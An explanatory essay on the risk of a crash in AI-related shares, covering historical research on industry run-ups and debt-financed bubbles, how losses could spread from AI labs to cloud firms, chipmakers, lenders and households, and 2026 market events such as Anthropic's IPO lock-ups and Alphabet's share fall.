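Greenwood and colleagues looked for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% over two years and had beaten the whole market by at least 100%. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, which excluded shares that were only recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from a peak within the next two years. Of the 40 run-ups they found, 21 ended in a crash. When they applied the same test to other countries, 53 of 107 run-ups crashed.

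| Rise over two years | Crashed within two years, United States | Crashed within two years, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

The paper is a reply to Eugene Fama, a Nobel-winning economist who defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Fama doubts that anyone can predict the decline. In 2016 he said, "Statistically, people have not come up with ways of identifying bubbles."

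Fama is right about average returns. Of the 40 American industries whose stocks had a 100% run-up, 21 crashed and lost 42% on average over the next two years, while the other 19 gained 46%, so an investor who bought all 40 would have roughly broken even. But the run-up made a crash almost four times as likely as usual. Betting on a crash is still hard, because the industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before they peaked.

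The features of a run-up that most helped to predict a crash were rising volatility, a sudden acceleration in prices, large gains among younger companies, new share issues and an expensive stock market overall. Sales growth did not help, because sales were growing fast in nearly all the run-ups. Anthropic's rapid growth is therefore weak evidence that AI shares are safe. These results come from only 40 cases, several of them from the same boom, and researchers already knew about the internet crash when they chose which features to test.

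AI shares have some of these features. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and some of Anthropic's existing shareholders sold about $250bn of shares in 2026. But the study measures issuance by the proportion of companies that listed or increased their share count by at least 5%, and Alphabet and Meta issued much less than that. Share prices have also become more volatile. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost over 30% of its value in the six weeks after its record on 6 October. A 40% fall across AI shares as a whole would count as a crash.

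### Why debt makes a crash worse

Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged Bubbles*, studied booms in house and share prices in 17 countries since 1870. They counted a boom as a bubble if prices rose far above their long-run trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. Share bubbles without unusually fast growth in lending did little lasting damage. Recessions were deeper and recoveries slower when lending had grown quickly, and housing bubbles built on debt did the most damage.

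Debt makes a crash worse because borrowers owe the same amount however far prices fall. They cut spending to make their payments, and lenders who have lost money lend less to everyone else. The two most recent American examples fit this pattern. The Nasdaq fell by 78% after 2000, but the economy barely shrank in 2001. After the mortgage losses of 2007 and 2008, the economy shrank by about 4%.

The AI boom is moving towards the more dangerous type, the kind financed by debt. Minevich cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of nearly $570bn of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 2% of American output. This borrowing is still much smaller than the mortgage boom, and most of the borrowers are companies, not households. But much of it is through bonds and loans from investment funds, and Jordà and colleagues measured bank lending, so their measure could miss a large part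 of it.

### From a lab to its suppliers

Suppose a lab with finances a little like OpenAI's collects $50bn a year from customers and spends $80bn, including $60bn to rent computers. Investors cover the $30bn gap until one year they refuse.

*The lab cuts its purchases.* It can draw on its savings for a while, but then it has to cut its spending on computing by half, to $30bn. A lab with plenty of cash would not need to make this cut, so the chain would stop here. Anthropic had $146.6bn of cash and available credit at the end of September, nearly five times the hypothetical lab's yearly shortfall.

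*Cloud companies lose $30bn of rent a year.* If the large cloud companies bear $20bn of that, they lose about 2.5% of their combined operating cash flow. They could easily afford this, and they could also rent the computers to someone else. A specialist cloud company that depended on the lab for most of its revenue might not survive.

*Chip orders would fall by more than rent.* If $100 of chips earns $40 of rent a year, a $30bn drop in annual rent leaves $75bn of chips idle. If cloud companies used those instead of ordering $75bn of new ones, a chipmaker that keeps 75 cents of each dollar of sales would lose about $56bn of profit. If it also owned $30bn of shares in the lab and their value halved, it would lose another $15bn on paper. For Nvidia, the total of $71bn would be only a little over three months' profit.

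*Lenders charge more.* The specialist cloud company in the earlier example borrowed $80m at 9% to buy $100m of chips, which left it $5.3m a year after loan payments. At 16%, the yearly payment rises from $24.7m to $28.6m and leaves $1.4m. Over the four years of the loan, the company would get back less than $6m of the $20m it put in, so it would stop buying chips unless it could charge more rent. Companies that don't need to borrow could keep building, and might buy their weaker rivals' equipment cheaply.

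The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 did pass 16% in October, according to Minevich, who also cites a Reuters estimate of a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. Such estimates usually come from the bond's price and tend to overstate the chance of default, because lenders want a higher return for taking a risk as well as compensation for the losses they expect. Even so, CoreWeave would struggle to fund more building by borrowing at 16%. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that borrowing costs have also risen for other AI borrowers with low credit ratings.

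Minevich reports that global funding for AI companies fell from $239.1bn in the first quarter of 2026 to $153.1bn in the second and $103.3bn in the third. Two very large rounds may explain most of that fall. OpenAI closed a $122bn round at the end of March, and Anthropic raised $65bn in the second quarter. If the figures include those rounds in full, the remaining funding was about $117bn, $88bn and $103bn, which looks more like a steady supply of money than a collapse. But OpenAI's difficulty in filling its latest round suggests that investors have become choosier about the largest deals.

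### From suppliers to everyone else

Lower investment would reduce economic growth directly. If the five large cloud companies cut a planned $800bn of capital expenditure by a quarter, they would spend $200bn less, or about 0.7% of American output. The effect on the American economy would be smaller because much of the equipment comes from abroad, so Taiwan and South Korea would share the loss.

Households would probably matter more. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) estimates that Americans cut their annual spending by about 3.2 cents for each dollar their shares lose. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, former second-highest official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), calculated in *The Economist* that a fall in share prices as large as the one after 2000 would cost American households over $20 trillion. At 3.2 cents in the dollar, they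 would cut spending by about $640bn a year, around 2% of US output.

Large cash earnings would not prevent this last step. A retired couple whose savings have fallen by a third will spend less even if every company they own is still profitable. Lower spending by households like theirs could also weaken the companies that were supposed to stop the spread, because Alphabet and Meta pay for their data centres mostly with advertising revenue, and businesses advertise less in a recession. The earnings that would limit the damage from a mild fall in AI shares could therefore shrink in a severe one.

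Central banks normally respond to a slump by cutting interest rates. That may be harder now, because the conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices and added to inflation, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Governments also have more debt, which limits how much they can spend to help.

### When insiders can sell

Company insiders usually promise not to sell their shares for a period after a listing, often 180 days. Until this *lock-up* ends, trading in a small number of shares sets the price of the whole company. Investors who think the price is too high can bet against it only by borrowing shares to sell, which is difficult when few are available, so optimists have more influence on the price.

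*DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) uses the expiry of lock-ups on insiders' shares to explain the internet crash. Internet shares returned over 1,000% in the two years to February 2000, while sceptics had trouble borrowing shares to bet against them. Then an unusually large number of lock-ups expired and insiders sold heavily. The timing fits, but investors were also losing patience with companies that were short of cash, so the expiries may only have speeded up the fall. An ordinary expiry has a small effect. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) studied 1,948 of them and found an average fall in the share price of about 1.5% over three days.

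Anthropic would be a much bigger test than any of those companies. It sold about 980 million shares to the public, and around 17 billion others exist, counting staff options and Amazon's notes. If holders sold 6% of those others, the number of shares in public hands would double. Anthropic's filing sets out several dates on which restricted shares may become eligible for sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Releasing shares in stages should avoid one enormous sale, but it gives investors more dates to worry about.

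MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.30 on 20 November, down from $111.50 at their first trade, and warns that the extra supply of shares could lower the price over the next year. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras had already fallen sharply in the six months after it listed, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Such losses affect employees who can't sell as well as public investors. Sales by insiders aren't necessarily a sign of bad news, since many staff have most of their wealth in one company and would sensibly want to sell some of their shares.

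### Other possible triggers

A company doesn't have to act as soon as its share price falls, but when a loan falls due, it must repay or refinance it. If a specialist cloud company refinanced $1bn at 16% instead of 9%, its yearly interest would rise from $90m to $160m. Borrowers that locked in low rates until the 2030s have time to wait for customers. Others may have to refinance when lenders are most nervous. Minevich expects a wave of distressed and underused data centres between 2028 and 2031, when many of Anthropic's larger bills also fall due.

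Cheaper rival models could start a fall in share prices. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, a loss of almost $600bn in market value, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost little to train. The shares recovered within months because customers kept buying chips. Cheaper AI can increase total spending if people use much more of it. But a lab with fixed computing bills could go bankrupt while the industry grows if its customers move to a cheaper model.

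*Slower cloud growth.* Amazon's cloud business had sales of $46.0bn in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Another year of 39% growth would take quarterly sales to about $64bn, while 20% growth would take them to $55bn, a difference of around $35bn a year. At 20%, the business would still be growing quickly, but Amazon would have paid for computers that customers didn't need yet.

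After Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections in early November, investors feared tougher rules on AI and data centres. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell by 5.5% in one day, Nvidia by 9% and AMD by 17%. The S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, fell by 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Voters had backed limits on data centres, which would slow construction. Fewer data centres would reduce chip sales but make a glut of computing less likely, so the news could be bad for Nvidia and good for owners of existing data centres.

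### How investors reacted to Alphabet's results

On 29 October 2026 Alphabet's shares fell by 12.64% to $283.82, the day after it reported spending $9.1bn more cash on equipment in the quarter than its operations brought in. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reports that revenue grew by 25%, cloud revenue grew by 103%, and cloud operating profit roughly tripled to $11.1bn. The fall in the share price cut the company's value by about half a trillion dollars, more than 50 times the cash shortfall.

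Investors seem to have doubted what Alphabet's spending would earn in later years. Negative free cash flow can't fully explain the fall, because it was already minus $5.9bn in the previous quarter, and Alphabet's plan to spend another $100bn in 2027 is only a fifth of the value it lost. Investors also had reason to worry about Google's search business, which still brings in half of Alphabet's revenue. Search revenue grew by 12%, and a Google executive said that the company was making less money from advertising in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Investors may therefore have feared that Alphabet was spending heavily on a technology that would weaken the business paying for it.

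Amazon reported results later the same day, and its shares fell by 5% in after-hours trading. Its cloud sales beat forecasts, but its advertising growth and its profit forecast for the next quarter disappointed investors. Both companies combined heavy spending with weak advertising, so these cases can't separate the effects of the two.

The fall in Alphabet's share price made little difference to its ability to pay for data centres. Raising $84.8bn takes about 261 million shares at the old price and 299 million at the new one, and the extra 38 million are only 0.3% of the company. The same percentage fall would have hurt a young company far more if it needed to sell a fifth of itself every year. The fall may have a greater effect on Alphabet's plans, because if shareholders keep punishing high spending, its managers have a reason to build less. Alphabet's suppliers would then lose orders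 even if nobody defaulted.

### What the official institutions expect

The Bank of England has become steadily more worried. In October 2025 its staff analysis *All chips in!* noted that some measures of American share prices were close to their peak in the internet boom. That December, its *Financial Stability Report* warned that lending losses could make a fall in AI shares more dangerous. By July 2026 the Bank thought that valuations had become more stretched and that a fall in AI shares could cause a sharp drop in the wider market, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*.

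The November 2026 report describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and more likely to spread trouble from one part of the financial system to another. Morningstar reports that the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week that month, before prices partly recovered. Some hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds that often borrow to make larger bets, amplified the price moves by reducing their borrowing. The Bank of England found little effect on other markets, but warned that a bigger shock could force such investors to sell government bonds as well.

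The Bank's evidence so far is fairly reassuring. The financial system kept working through a $4 trillion loss, which is more than Britain produces in a year. But the falls were too short to test whether weaker borrowers could refinance, the step in the spread of losses that worries the Bank most.

Other institutions have given similar warnings. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter lending, would cut global growth that year by about 0.4 percentage points, a slowdown well short of a global recession. The BIS judged the risks moderate that month but had become more concerned about debt by the summer. In a survey for the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2025, about three in ten market participants named a change in sentiment about AI as a risk to the financial system.

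Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, summed up the risk for investors as "Not everybody always wins" (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). In remarks published on 9 November, he also said AI investment was helping the British economy do better than expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*). Britain would therefore lose a source of growth if the investment stopped.

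### The case for no crash

In October 2025 the Goldman Sachs strategist Peter Oppenheimer argued that technology shares were not yet in a bubble, because profits explained most of their rise and the leading companies had strong finances. His point about profits has held up well, since Nvidia's shares are far cheaper relative to its profits than Cisco's were in 2000. But his point about finances has weakened, because the large cloud companies have sold several times as many bonds in 2026 as in any year from 2018 to 2024.

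Prices may also have fallen far enough already. On 23 November Morningstar's analysts valued Anthropic at $92 a share, slightly above the market price of $88.30. The same firm had valued SpaceX at less than half its listing price, so it doesn't approve of every popular share. History also leaves room for optimism, since 19 of the 40 run-ups did not crash within two years.

Optimists can also accept that some companies will fail. If OpenAI or a specialist cloud company ran out of money, a richer rival could take over its customers, computers and staff. The failures would then stop early, and AI would keep spreading even though some of its investors lost their money. This seems more likely than a general collapse while demand for computing exceeds supply, because other companies would quickly rent any idle chips. It becomes less likely once the data centres now under construction open.

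On 4 December, the Nasdaq fell nearly 2% and Nvidia fell 7.36% as traders again questioned whether AI revenue would cover the industry's commitments, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

### Who would lose money

Shareholders would lose first and probably most. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of American-held shares, so they would bear most of the loss in dollars. Poorer savers would lose less but may depend more on their savings, especially near retirement. Many own AI shares without choosing them, because pension and index funds buy the largest companies automatically. Gopinath estimated that investors outside the United States could lose over $15 trillion in a fall like the one after 2000.

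Investors' losses would depend as much on when they bought as on which company they chose. At a share price of $88.30, people who bought Anthropic shares at the first trade were down 21%, buyers in the public offering were up 6%, and investors from the private round in May were up 50%. A further fall would hurt the newest shareholders most. Staff would lose part of their savings and might lose their jobs at the same time.

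Lenders lose money when a borrower defaults, but their bonds can lose value long before that. If investors demand a 16% yield, a bond that pays 9% interest and has four and a half years left will trade at about 79 cents on the dollar. Insurers and pension funds hold many of the safer data centre bonds, and their losses would reach ordinary people slowly, through lower pensions or higher premiums. Banks have lent to some of the investment funds that make riskier loans, so they could lose money even on projects they did not finance directly.

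Construction workers and suppliers would lose work as soon as companies cancelled projects, just as telecom workers did after 2000. The labs' customers might even gain, because owners with idle computers would have to cut their prices, and a business that rents AI by the month owes nothing to the people who paid for the data centre.
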